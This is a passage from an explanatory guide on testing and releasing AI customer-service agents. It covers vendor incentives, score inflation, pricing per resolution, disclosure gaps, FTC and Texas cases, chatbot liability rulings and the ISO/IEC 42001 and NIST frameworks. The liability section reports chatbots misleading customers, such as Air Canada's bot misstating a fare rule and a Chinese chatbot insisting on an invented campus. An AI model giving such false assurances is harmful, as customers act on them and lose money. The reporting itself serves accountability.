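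| Next decision | 20 April, after 100 new scenarios under version 3 of the criteria |

The raw counts matter because a later reader can recalculate the uncertainty from "92 of 100" but not from "92%". The exclusions also have to match what the released software does. Rasa's guide gives the example of a travel assistant that fails to establish a customer's identity, and warns against relabelling that case "out of scope" unless the released product also makes the task unavailable. The shop's record has the same weakness until the agent hands every gift return to staff.

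Rasa recommends writing "unknown" where evidence is missing and assigning the smallest experiment that could settle the question. For gift returns, the experiment could be ten new scenarios and an hour with the returns clerk.

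## What vendors gain and lose by testing their own agents

On the refund agent's release record, the head of returns accepts the remaining risk. But the integrator built the agent, ran the tests, reported the 92 passes, and may get paid only when the agent goes live. A vendor that publishes test results for its own ready-made agent has a similar interest in a good score.

### Why an early launch can pay

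If most of the integrator's fee is due at launch, each extra week of testing costs the firm wages and delays its income. The shop buying the agent can't easily tell whether that week is needed, because it sees a score and perhaps a few conversations but not the prompt. In *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*, Webber and Newkirk (2026) warn that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification.

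Many mistakes are also discovered late. A wrong payment may appear only in the monthly accounts, and a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may never complain. By then the integrator has been paid, and the shop or the customer bears the loss.

If the integrator considers only its own money, more testing is worthwhile when

chance that the shop notices the mistakes × what the integrator then loses > cost of the extra work

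In the earlier calculation, an agent that was right 90% of the time made extra mistakes that cost the shop €2,000 a month. Suppose the integrator could prevent them with two more weeks of work, costing €4,000. The shop would save that much in two months. But if there is only a 25% chance that the shop notices the mistakes, and the integrator would then lose a maintenance contract worth €6,000, the work is worth €1,500 to the integrator, so it would do better to launch. At a 70% chance, the work would be worth €4,200, and the integrator would keep testing.

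These figures are invented, and there seems to be no study of how often integrators launch too early for this reason. Plenty of builders would do the extra work out of professional pride. The calculation mainly shows that how much the client notices and how much the supplier stands to lose can change the decision.

### How a score can rise without a lie

A vendor can make up an accuracy figure or keep quoting one it knows is wrong. But a score can also rise through a series of choices that each look reasonable. Suppose an agent passes 82 of its 100 scenarios, and the builder goes through the 18 failures:

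| What the builder does | Why it seems reasonable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all 100 scenarios once | – | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Drops six scenarios, four of which the agent failed | The simulated customer behaved oddly | 80 of 94 (85%) |
| Counts three clumsy conversations as passes | The customer got the right refund in the end | 83 of 94 (88%) |
| Runs the suite three times and reports the best result | The platform was slow on the other two runs | About 86 of 94 (91%) |

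(The last row is an average, and assumes that every conversation has the same chance of success.)

All of these reasons could be true. Simulated customers do cause some failures, and the shop might well accept a clumsy conversation that ends correctly. But the builder has examined only the failures. Nobody has checked the 82 passes for scenarios that were too easy or conversations the grader passed by mistake, so every correction raises the score. The builder can guard against this by reviewing a sample of passes just as closely and asking whether it would have made the same changes if the agent had scored 95%.

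Vendors can also choose which true figure to advertise. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* is a customer story about Intercom, which makes the customer service AI agent Fin. Further down, the page gives Fin's average resolution rate "out of the box" as 51%. A shop that planned its staffing around 86% would have far too few people if it got only average results.

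### Paying for each resolved conversation

A client can avoid paying the full price at launch by choosing a vendor that charges for results. Intercom sells its AI agent, Fin, this way. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists the standard price as $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

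Intercom decides which conversations count as resolved, and these can include ones where the customer gave up. Under its terms, it charges for an assumed resolution if a customer is frustrated with the answer from Fin, its AI agent, and leaves. Fin should pass frustrated customers to staff, which is free, but it first has to detect the frustration. Intercom can also charge after a customer has asked for a person, if the client has told Fin to collect information before a handover and the customer stops replying without providing it.

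Fin's own marketing piece, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, criticises an older measure, the share of conversations that end without a handover, because it can't distinguish a satisfied customer from one who gave up. Assumed resolutions are stricter, since they count only conversations in which Fin gave an actual answer and the customer asked no follow-up question. But neither measure shows whether a customer who left without replying was satisfied.

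For a wrong answer, the vendor's expected income is

$0.99 × (1 − chance that the customer comes back to the conversation)

Charging only for answers that customers don't dispute rewards accuracy much more when customers can recognise a mistake. If Fin wrongly tells a customer that a parcel has arrived, the customer will probably object straight away. Assuming a 90% chance of an objection, the vendor earns an average of about 10 cents from the wrong answer. A customer who is wrongly told that it's too late to return a faulty kettle may believe it. Assuming a 20% chance of an objection, the vendor earns an average of about 79 cents, whereas it would earn nothing from an ordinary handover to staff.

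Pricing by results still has advantages over a fee at launch. Intercom doesn't charge if a procedure fails to finish or if Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply. It also takes a resolution off the bill if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period, though the terms don't mention customers who telephone instead. The vendor therefore loses money on many of its agent's failures, which gives it more reason to keep improving the agent after launch than an integrator that has already received its whole fee.

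These pricing details can affect how a client sets its safety limits. Suppose the shop wants staff to approve every refusal, about 100 a month. If it writes a Fin procedure that ends in a handover, each handover costs $0.99, or about $99 a month, on top of staff time. If it uses a general escalation rule instead, the handovers are free. Intercom explains the charge for planned handovers by saying that some clients need a person in the process, for instance to meet compliance requirements. That is a fair reason, but a small shop could easily choose the more expensive set-up without realising.

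The shop can check the resolution rate, because Intercom reports assumed and confirmed resolutions separately. Suppose Fin resolves 600 of its 1,000 conversations, 200 confirmed and 400 assumed, and the shop pays $594. A member of staff reads 50 of the assumed ones and finds ten where the customer clearly didn't get the right answer. That suggests the same is true of about 80 of the 400, though the true number could be from about 45 to 130. Excluding those 80 would lower the rate from 60% to roughly 52%. The sample should also include a few confirmed resolutions, because a customer can be grateful for a wrong answer.

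### What vendors publish about their tests

A client that wants to compare the safety of vendors' agents before signing will find little public information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. It covers 45 pieces of information about each agent, including eight on safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in that group (56%), compared with about 8% of entries in the rest of the index.

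Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports safety tests of the agent and not just of the model inside it. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from frontier developers. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. For half of the agents, the developers did refer to a general safety framework. The researchers worry about a mild form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles but share the supporting evidence selectively.

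The gaps were widest for business platforms, the group closest to what the shop might buy. Of their safety entries, 66% had no information, compared with 44% for chat assistants. For example, an outside firm had tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

A missing entry doesn't prove that a vendor ran no tests, because the researchers used public information and a vendor may show its results to a client that asks. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some documents will also have changed in the past year.

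The index covers agents that attract a lot of public interest or come from large or prominent developers, and it leaves out agents built for one kind of job, so it can't show what small firms do. A six-person integrator with no public documentation might give its client every test result, or it might have no results to give. The index does show that a small firm can't expect to find comparable safety figures even for the best-known products.

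### When regulators questioned a vendor's figures

Two official cases in the United States concern accuracy figures that vendors gave for their own AI products. These figures resemble the pass rate an integrator might quote, although neither product was an agent.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) suggests the tool fell short because its model was trained to classify academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing text. An integrator makes a similar mistake if it tests a refund agent only on polite customers with receipts and then presents the score as if it applied to all customers.

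The FTC's press release applies the 53% figure to general-purpose content, while its analysis applies it to non-academic AI-generated text. If the analysis is right, the figure measures how often the tool detected AI-generated text but not how often it mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. A buyer needs both rates, as with an LLM judge.

Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC can issue such a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The FTC gave the consent order final approval on August 28, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). Under the order, Workado may advertise how well its detection products work only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. The proposed version also required it to post a description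 of the evidence online within a day of making a claim.

The order doesn't bind other vendors, but its reasoning could apply to them. The FTC's complaint covered claims that were "not substantiated" as well as false ones, so a vendor could get into trouble without intending to deceive anyone. It's less clear how much evidence is enough. In a note to clients, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that vendors will probably need information about how the model was tested and how it was trained.

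Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a hallucination being false or misleading output. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company, saying that at least four major hospitals were using the software and that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". The announcement didn't include a measured rate, so the public can't tell whether the advertised rate was wrong, or by how much.

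Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system selected summaries at random and used a second AI to flag possible severe hallucinations, which a physician then reviewed. Physicians never saw the errors that the second AI missed, so the company would have counted too few unless it corrected for this. If the second AI caught only half of the errors, the true rate would be twice the reported one. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the company would also have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors.

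Pieces pointed out that there was no industry standard for classifying these errors, which is a reasonable defence for inventing its own measure. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) explains that the settlement required the company to disclose what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculated the result. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company could instead have a third party substantiate the figure. The settlement didn't require a fine. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's announcement had misrepresented the agreement.

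The shop can ask its integrator for the same two things, the definition of a pass and the scoring method, without waiting for a regulator.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked, applied within the 90 days and got no refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the difference.

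In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, who had waited 15 months, 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

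A vendor with terms like Intercom's might have collected its fee for the chatbot's answer. Moffatt got a clear answer, acted on it and later complained by email rather than in the chat. Someone reading the chat without knowing the fare rules would not have spotted the mistake.

The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The airline had provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. A firm with a dated record of its tests would at least have some evidence of care, though the decision doesn't establish how much testing would have been enough.

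A German court has since reached a similar result. A chatbot run by Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, falsely described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. The company's website had never made that claim about them, according to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. The website had advertised specialist titles held by other doctors, some of whom had left. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, the law firm Härting reports. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). The ruling wasn't final as of June, and the court had allowed an appeal (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

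Companies that run the AI they develop have had mixed results in court. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Munich ruling from May 2026 that held Google directly liable after its AI search summaries wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. The court issued an interim injunction, and Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to Security Management. In China, a chatbot invented a university campus, insisted that the campus existed and offered compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026, Sixth Tone reports, and the judgment is final. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

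None of these cases decided how a client and its integrator should share a loss. Air Canada and Aesthetify were each held responsible for their own chatbot, and no outside supplier was a defendant. A shop in their position would have to pay the customer and then try to recover the money from the integrator, and whether it could would depend largely on the contract between them.

Most customers who are wrongly refused a refund will never take their case to a tribunal. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 30 refunds a month, worth €40 each, and one customer in ten gets the decision reversed. Each month the shop pays back €120, and the other customers lose €1,080 in total. The integrator loses nothing unless the shop complains or leaves. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives an integrator little reason to test for small losses spread over many customers.

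### The case for letting the builder test

Even so, there are good reasons for the builder to do much of the testing. It knows which tool sometimes times out, which line of the prompt was a hurried fix and which cases used to fail. An outsider might need weeks to learn this. Staufer and colleagues also stress that tests of an agent depend on where it works, which tools it has and how much freedom it gets. This argument rests on the builder's knowledge rather than its incentives, so it holds even if clients can't compare vendors. It supports having the builder write many of the tests, but not having the builder alone choose the final scenarios or decide which failures count.

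Renewals can also keep a builder honest. If an integrator's agent annoys a shop's customers, the shop can cancel its monthly contract without comparing vendors, but it has to notice the problem first. Renewals therefore protect the shop much better against slow replies and obvious errors than against wrong refusals that nobody reports.

Reputation protects clients least when they can't compare vendors. Suppose two integrators build equally good agents. One reports 82%, and the other uses the series of choices described earlier to report 91%. A shop that can't see how they tested will probably hire the second, so a firm can lose business by testing honestly. Chris Mufarrige, an FTC official, made a similar point about Workado, warning that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate vendors to reach customers.

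Reputation is a stronger check on vendors when failures become public, as happened when Cursor's support agent invented a login policy. A vendor with thousands of clients has a lot to lose from one such story. A small integrator has less to fear if its clients don't know each other, although a firm that depends on referrals in one town or trade may be more careful than a large vendor.

The cost of outside testing is a serious objection, especially for small projects. If the refund agent costs €10,000 to build and an outside test costs €5,000, the test adds 50% to the cost. That might still be worthwhile for an agent that could lose the shop €2,000 a month, but it is hard to justify for one that only drafts replies for staff. This objection holds whether or not clients can compare vendors. An outside tester may also have reasons to please whoever pays it.

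With less work, the shop could run about 30 of its own cases that the integrator hasn't seen. An agent with a true pass rate of 82% would fail about five of them, compared with about three at 91%. That difference is too small to prove the integrator's figure wrong, but five failures would give the shop good reason to ask how the integrator arrived at it.

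## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST documents require before release

A shop that can't check its integrator's pass rate may look for other signs of good work, such as a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or a promise to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both documents cover the decision to release an AI system, but neither sets a pass mark.

### How a management system standard works

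ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its work, such as who makes decisions, which records they keep and how they correct mistakes. ISO 9001 does this for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A product standard, by contrast, might limit how hot a kettle's handle can get, and a laboratory can test any kettle against that limit. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, along with the processes for achieving them (ISO/IEC, 2023).

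The standard applies to organisations of any size. Its definition of an organisation includes a sole trader, so a six-person firm can adopt it.

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain the main requirements. The firm must decide which activities its management system covers, write an AI policy, assess risks, carry out its plans, audit itself and correct problems. Annex A adds controls, which are measures that limit risk. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati (2026) count 38 of them in *AI Governance and Assurance*, a presentation from the British certifier BSI.

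A firm doesn't have to use all 38 controls. It writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the ones it needs and explains why it included or omitted each control. According to the standard's definitions, controls may not always have the intended effect. An agent might, for example, exceed a refund limit that exists only in its prompt.

### Impact, testing and suppliers

Before release, the firm has to assess how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the assessment must cover the system's deployment, its intended use and any foreseeable misuse. For the refund agent, such misuse includes a customer trying to collect someone else's refund.

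The assessment also has to cover harm to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, even though the shop's accounts don't show it.

Control A.6.2.4 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 covers "verification and validation" (AI Verify Foundation, 2024). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does its job in real use. For example, an agent that applies the shop's written 30-day limit to a faulty kettle passes verification but fails validation. The control requires the firm to define and document how it will do both checks and to specify criteria for using them.

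Three further controls require the integrator to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers, make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, and consider its customers' needs. The integrator has little influence over a large developer, but it can record which version of the model it uses, when the developer will retire that version, and who will pay for new tests when that happens.

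A client that adopts the standard has duties too. *Intended use of the AI system*, a guide by the British consultancy AvISO, says that the organisation must use an AI system according to its intended uses and documentation. If the integrator's documentation excludes gift returns, a client that follows the standard can't simply let the agent handle them. Most small shops won't have adopted the standard, so the integrator needs the same restriction in its contract and preferably in the software.

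### The firm sets its own release criteria

The control closest to a release gate is A.6.2.5, on deployment. According to AvISO's *AI system deployment*, the organisation documents a deployment plan and ensures that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. The accompanying guidance recommends "a set of requirements to be met prior to release and deployment", which some firms call release criteria. These can include passing tests, reaching performance targets, completing user trials and getting managers' approval.

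The guidance doesn't specify which tests or figures to use. One firm could require 14 passes in 20 conversations, while another could require 99% of valid refund requests to succeed and no payments to strangers. Either firm could satisfy the control if it can show that its requirements are appropriate and that it has met them.

ISO/IEC deliberately left this open. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 says the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and a note in the definitions says the organisation sets its own AI objectives, consistent with its AI policy. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, describes the controls on an AI system's life cycle as placing requirements on the process while leaving "many details undefined". The slides also distinguish the controls in Annex A, which use "shall", from the guidance in Annex B, which mostly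 uses "should".

Annex B's guidance on A.6.2.4 does point firms towards good tests. It suggests considering how well the test data represent the intended use and defining acceptable error rates. A firm that followed both suggestions would end up with something like the separate marks for wrong payments and wrong refusals, but it would still choose the acceptable error rate itself.

The deployment guidance also notes that a firm may deploy the software and the model separately. This matters to an integrator because the model can change while the integrator's own code stays the same. A deployment plan that covers only new versions of the code would leave out model changes, which are the most likely to invalidate the tests.

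### What the auditor checks

A firm can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. To get a certificate, it hires a certification body, which normally audits it in two stages. The first mainly covers the firm's documents and readiness, and the second covers whether the firm does what the documents describe. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits during that time.

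*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the industry group AIQI Consortium, confirms that the certificate applies to the management system. It adds that a new organisation may be able to get one before it is fully operational, if it can show evidence that its procedures, policies and governance are in place. An integrator could therefore be certified before releasing its first agent.

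Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. It was published in July 2025 and supplements the general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). National accreditation bodies use both to check the certifiers. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of the requirements in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

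Several of these rules protect the auditor's independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. During an audit, it can point out an opportunity for improvement but can't recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor who notices that every simulated customer is polite could say that the tests look narrow, but shouldn't write the missing scenarios.

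The firm being audited still pays the certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The general rules reduce this conflict, but don't remove it, by requiring the certifier to evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its judgement.

Every auditor on the team needs to know about AI and auditing, but technical knowledge of the client's work can be spread across the team. Together, the auditors must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. If the refund agent had been turning away customers with faulty goods, good auditors might find that nobody had been responsible for checking the shop's policy against consumer law.

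Audits rely on samples, so they can miss a bad release. Suppose an integrator has released ten agents and skipped its own release checks for one of them. An auditor who picks three release records at random has a 30% chance of picking that agent's record.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent. This covers damage that arises when an organisation breaches its obligations under ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, and a note in NABCB's checklist explains that it "is not product liability". If a certified integrator builds an agent for a shop and the agent pays strangers, the shop shouldn't expect the certifier to cover the loss.

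### The scope printed on the certificate

A certificate applies only to the activities in its scope statement. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from another British certifier, explains that the statement should give the organisation's role (such as AI developer or AI user), the activities it covers and their boundaries. One example statement covers a platform that checks and reports sales data and is used only by managers in sales and marketing.

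A certificate like that would give the shop no information about how the integrator builds refund agents. AIQI Consortium notes that a single department of a larger organisation can count as the organisation, so a big vendor may hold a certificate that doesn't cover the team that built the product. The shop should look for words like "development of customer service agents for clients" on the certificate, and ask for the statement of applicability to see whether the firm has excluded any controls on testing and deployment.

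Even a certificate with the right scope is easy to misread, because an audit of the management system doesn't measure how often the product is right. Two clients of the certifier BSI may have excellent products, but their testimonials in its sales presentation credit the certification with more than the audit measures. A manager at Tonic Easy Medical says that because of the certification, doctors can trust the system's guidance to be "reliable, accurate, and transparent". The chief executive of Umony describes it as a way to tell banks that "it's safe to let this system review your data".

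BSI sells that measurement separately, as its AI Performance service. A client sends in its models, datasets and reported results. BSI tests the models, checks the figures and issues a report and a letter of confirmation. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati say this service complements ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The tasks it supports include classification, finding objects in images and identifying people from biometric data. Their list doesn't include agents that hold conversations and use tools, so the integrator couldn't use the service to confirm its 92 passes.

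### What certification takes for six people

There is little good evidence on how long certification takes a small firm or what it costs. ISO-Docs' *ISO 42001 Certification Requirements* gives an estimate of three to four months for a small organisation, but ISO-Docs sells document templates and has an interest in making the process look manageable. AIQI Consortium doesn't give a number of audit days because it depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system and on the firm's experience with other standards. It warns that firms without ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 may first have to set up basics such as regular reviews.

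Suppose one person at the integrator spends half their time on certification for three and a half months. That is about 37 working days, or roughly €15,000 at €400 a day, before the certifier's fee. Certification would then cost more than the €10,000 refund agent. Spread over ten clients, the cost is €1,500 each, which is easier to justify if some of them will buy only from a certified firm.

The internal audit is awkward for a firm this small because the person who wrote the tests can't credibly audit them, and the certifier isn't allowed to. A colleague from another project could do it, and the standard also lets the firm bring in an outsider. An outsider who spends a day reading failed conversations may be more useful to the firm than the certificate.

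BSI's named clients include KPMG Australia, the Indian bank Axis and smaller technology companies. BSI chose which clients to name, so the list doesn't show how common certification is among small integrators. Nor is the lack of a certificate evidence of poor testing.

### NIST's go/no-go item

NIST published its free, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. Firms set policies and responsibilities under "govern", describe the system's purpose and possible harms under "map", test it under "measure" and act on the results under "manage".

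Item MANAGE 1.1 of the NIST framework is the release decision. Someone determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed", as worded in NIST's table matching the framework to a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. These questions are separate because the refund agent might handle returns well and still be unfit for release if it sometimes shows one customer's order to another.

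MANAGE 1.1 doesn't specify who decides, but GOVERN 2.3 makes the organisation's leaders responsible for decisions about the risks of deployment. At the six-person firm, the leader may also have helped write the prompt.

Other items describe the evidence that should come before the decision:

- The organisation sets its own risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) and shows that the remaining risk doesn't exceed it (MEASURE 2.6).
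- It examines what errors could cost, including costs other than money (MAP 3.2).
- Experts who weren't front-line developers, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments (MEASURE 1.3).
- Tests show how the system performs in conditions similar to those of its real use (MEASURE 2.3).
- The organisation shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply beyond the test conditions (MEASURE 2.5).
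- It documents the risks it can't or won't measure (MEASURE 1.1) and those that remain for buyers and users (MANAGE 1.4).

These items cover the quality of the evidence in more detail than A.6.2.5 does. A test suite of 100 polite customers with receipts would have trouble meeting MEASURE 2.3, however well the agent scored. An integrator that had never tested gift returns would have to record that gap for the shop.

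NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American privacy group EPIC, picks out several for MEASURE 2.5, including testing the system in situations that differ from its normal use and checking that a stand-in measure reflects what the firm wants to know. The share of conversations that end without a handover would fail that check. A copy of NIST's text in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.3* also cautions that performance estimates aren't enough without a deeper understanding of the setting where people will use the system.

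In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, which applies the general framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. It comes closer to a release gate than the framework does, because it suggests setting minimum performance thresholds and reviewing them as part of a "go/no-go" decision. Like the framework, it leaves the organisation to choose the thresholds. The profile also suggests not drawing conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, and warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be unsystematic or poorly matched to the system's real use.

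### Drafts since January 2026

NIST's newer documents give more help with the tests themselves, though most are still drafts. AI 800-2, an initial public draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* groups the practices into three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff, including those at firms that deploy AI built by others, but NIST also invited comments from buyers and integrators until March 31.

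NIST says evaluators can't answer every question about a system with automated benchmarks, but that benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. That describes the six-person firm fairly well. Under the draft, evaluators define their objective before they choose a benchmark. If the shop's objective is that the agent never refuses a refund to someone entitled to one, the integrator can't show that the agent meets it by quoting the model's score on a public test that uses another shop's policy.

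Princeton University researchers objected in comments on the draft that it concentrates on what models can do. They urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation, since an accurate system can still be unreliable. AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of benchmark scores, addresses part of this problem.

A more recent draft, NIST's AI 200-2, is better suited to an integrator that has to write its own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the draft, which came out in August and was open for comment until October 6. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

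For the refund agent, one event could be 60 attempts to collect a stranger's refund, and the tool could be a program that checks the test payment system. The data would relate to whether the agent protects customers' money. The method covers agents and is meant for organisations that build their own evaluations rather than use one-size-fits-all tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from ANSI, the body that coordinates American standards.

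NIST's outline for a possible testing standard, *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation*, notes that some criteria are testable in theory but infeasible to test in practice. For a small firm, an error rate below one in 100,000, like the one Pieces Technologies advertised, is such a criterion. A firm that requires it for release will either never release anything or end up ignoring the requirement.

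NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, promotes common standards and protocols for agents and research into their security and identity, but it doesn't provide release criteria for individual agents. NIST has also been developing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 proposal included one overlay for a single agent and another for several agents working together.

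The overlays could help the integrator check the limits on its agent, such as who can raise the refund cap and whether the agent's account can read orders it doesn't need. They concern security, so an agent that met all of them could still get the returns policy wrong.

### The refund agent's file

An integrator that followed both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework would hold roughly these documents for the refund agent:

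| Document | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clause 4.3 | MAP 3.3 | The agent handles returns for customers who write in English |
| Impact assessment | Clause 6.1.4, A.5 | MAP 3.2 | What wrong refusals, wrong payments and leaked orders cost the shop and its customers |
| Test plan | A.6.2.4 | MEASURE 2.1 and 2.5 | The scenarios, the graders and the pass marks |
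| Release record | A.6.2.5 | MANAGE 1.1 | The results, the decision and the name of the person who took it |
| Limits and remaining risks | A.8.2 | MANAGE 1.4 | Gift returns not tested, staff approve every refusal |
| Division of responsibilities | A.10.2 | GOVERN 6.1 | Who reacts when the model changes and who pays for new tests |
| Monitoring plan | A.6.2.6 | MEASURE 2.4 | The weekly scenarios and the complaints that stop the agent |

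(NIST's own table matches MANAGE 1.1 with verification and validation, which it lists twice, and leaves out deployment. That may be a slip.)

The one-page release record from March 20 already contains much of this. The firm would mainly need to add the impact assessment and the division of responsibilities, which might take a few days for an agent this simple. Certification requires more, including an AI policy, internal audits, management reviews and records of staff competence.

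A weak test suite could still satisfy A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5 on paper. Suppose the integrator writes 20 scenarios, all with polite customers who have their receipts, and sets the pass mark at 14. The agent passes 17 and the founder signs the approval. The firm has documented its tests, set criteria, met them before release and recorded an approval, as the two controls require. But with 17 passes in 20, the agent's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%, even if real customers were as easy as the simulated ones.

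The auditor is most likely to catch this by comparing the firm's documents with each other. If the impact assessment lists the wrongful refusal of faulty goods as a serious harm but none of the 20 scenarios includes faulty goods, the auditor can ask how the firm decided that its release requirements were appropriate. ISOQAR's guidance supports that question, since it advises firms to compare impact assessment results with "established thresholds" and plan a remedy if the system doesn't meet them.

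That check works less well if the impact assessment is as thin as the tests. If neither covers faulty goods, the file is consistent, and an auditor will notice the omission only if they know something about returns. AIQI Consortium says that technical experts may support auditors in assessing evaluation criteria. However, an expert in language models might not think of faulty goods. The shop's head of returns would probably spot the gap within minutes, so the shop has good reason to read the impact assessment before it accepts the agent.

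The same 20 scenarios would fall well short of NIST's framework if the firm applied it honestly, because they don't resemble the conditions of real use and the founder who built the agent also assessed it. But NIST offers no certification for the framework, so no one audits firms for it. A careless integrator can claim to follow the framework, and the shop will learn that the claim is false only by asking for the documents. After the FTC's case against Workado, an American firm that advertises such a claim should be able to support it.

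### Where the law refers to these documents

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are both voluntary, but some laws offer some protection to firms that follow them. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

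The Texas law gives firms a reason to test and keep records, but it would rarely matter for the refund agent, because counting the 30 days from the wrong date isn't one of the practices it prohibits.

Colorado's AI act of 2024 was broader in its original form, covering AI used for important decisions in areas such as lending and employment. Compliance with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 could form part of a firm's defence. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect, so a firm should read the current text before relying on that defence.

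Once the Commission has cited a technical standard as a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is poorly suited to this role because, as AIQI Consortium explains, it focuses on an organisation's practices, while the act targets individual AI systems.

European standards bodies have therefore drafted a separate document, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the act requires from providers of high-risk AI. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati describe it as product-focused and as the first harmonised standard for that part of the act. It was still a draft when they gave their talk in March 2026, and a draft can't create a presumption of compliance.

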